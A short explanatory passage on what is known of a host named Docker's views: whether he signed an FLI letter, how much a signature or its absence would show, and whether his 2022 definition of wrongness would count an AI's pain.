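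There is no sign that Docker signed that letter or any of FLI's others. A signature would have been good evidence of a personal view, because FLI confirms signatures by email, has its staff review them, and for some also contacts the signatory directly or finds a public declaration. The lack of one is much weaker evidence, since a host might support a ban but prefer not to campaign for it.

Docker also does not seem to have said whether he thinks an AI could be conscious or feel pain, even though he discussed machine consciousness with Simon Rosenqvist on the old show. His 2022 definition of wrongness covers all pleasure and pain for the rest of the universe's lifetime, so an AI's pain would count if an AI could feel any.
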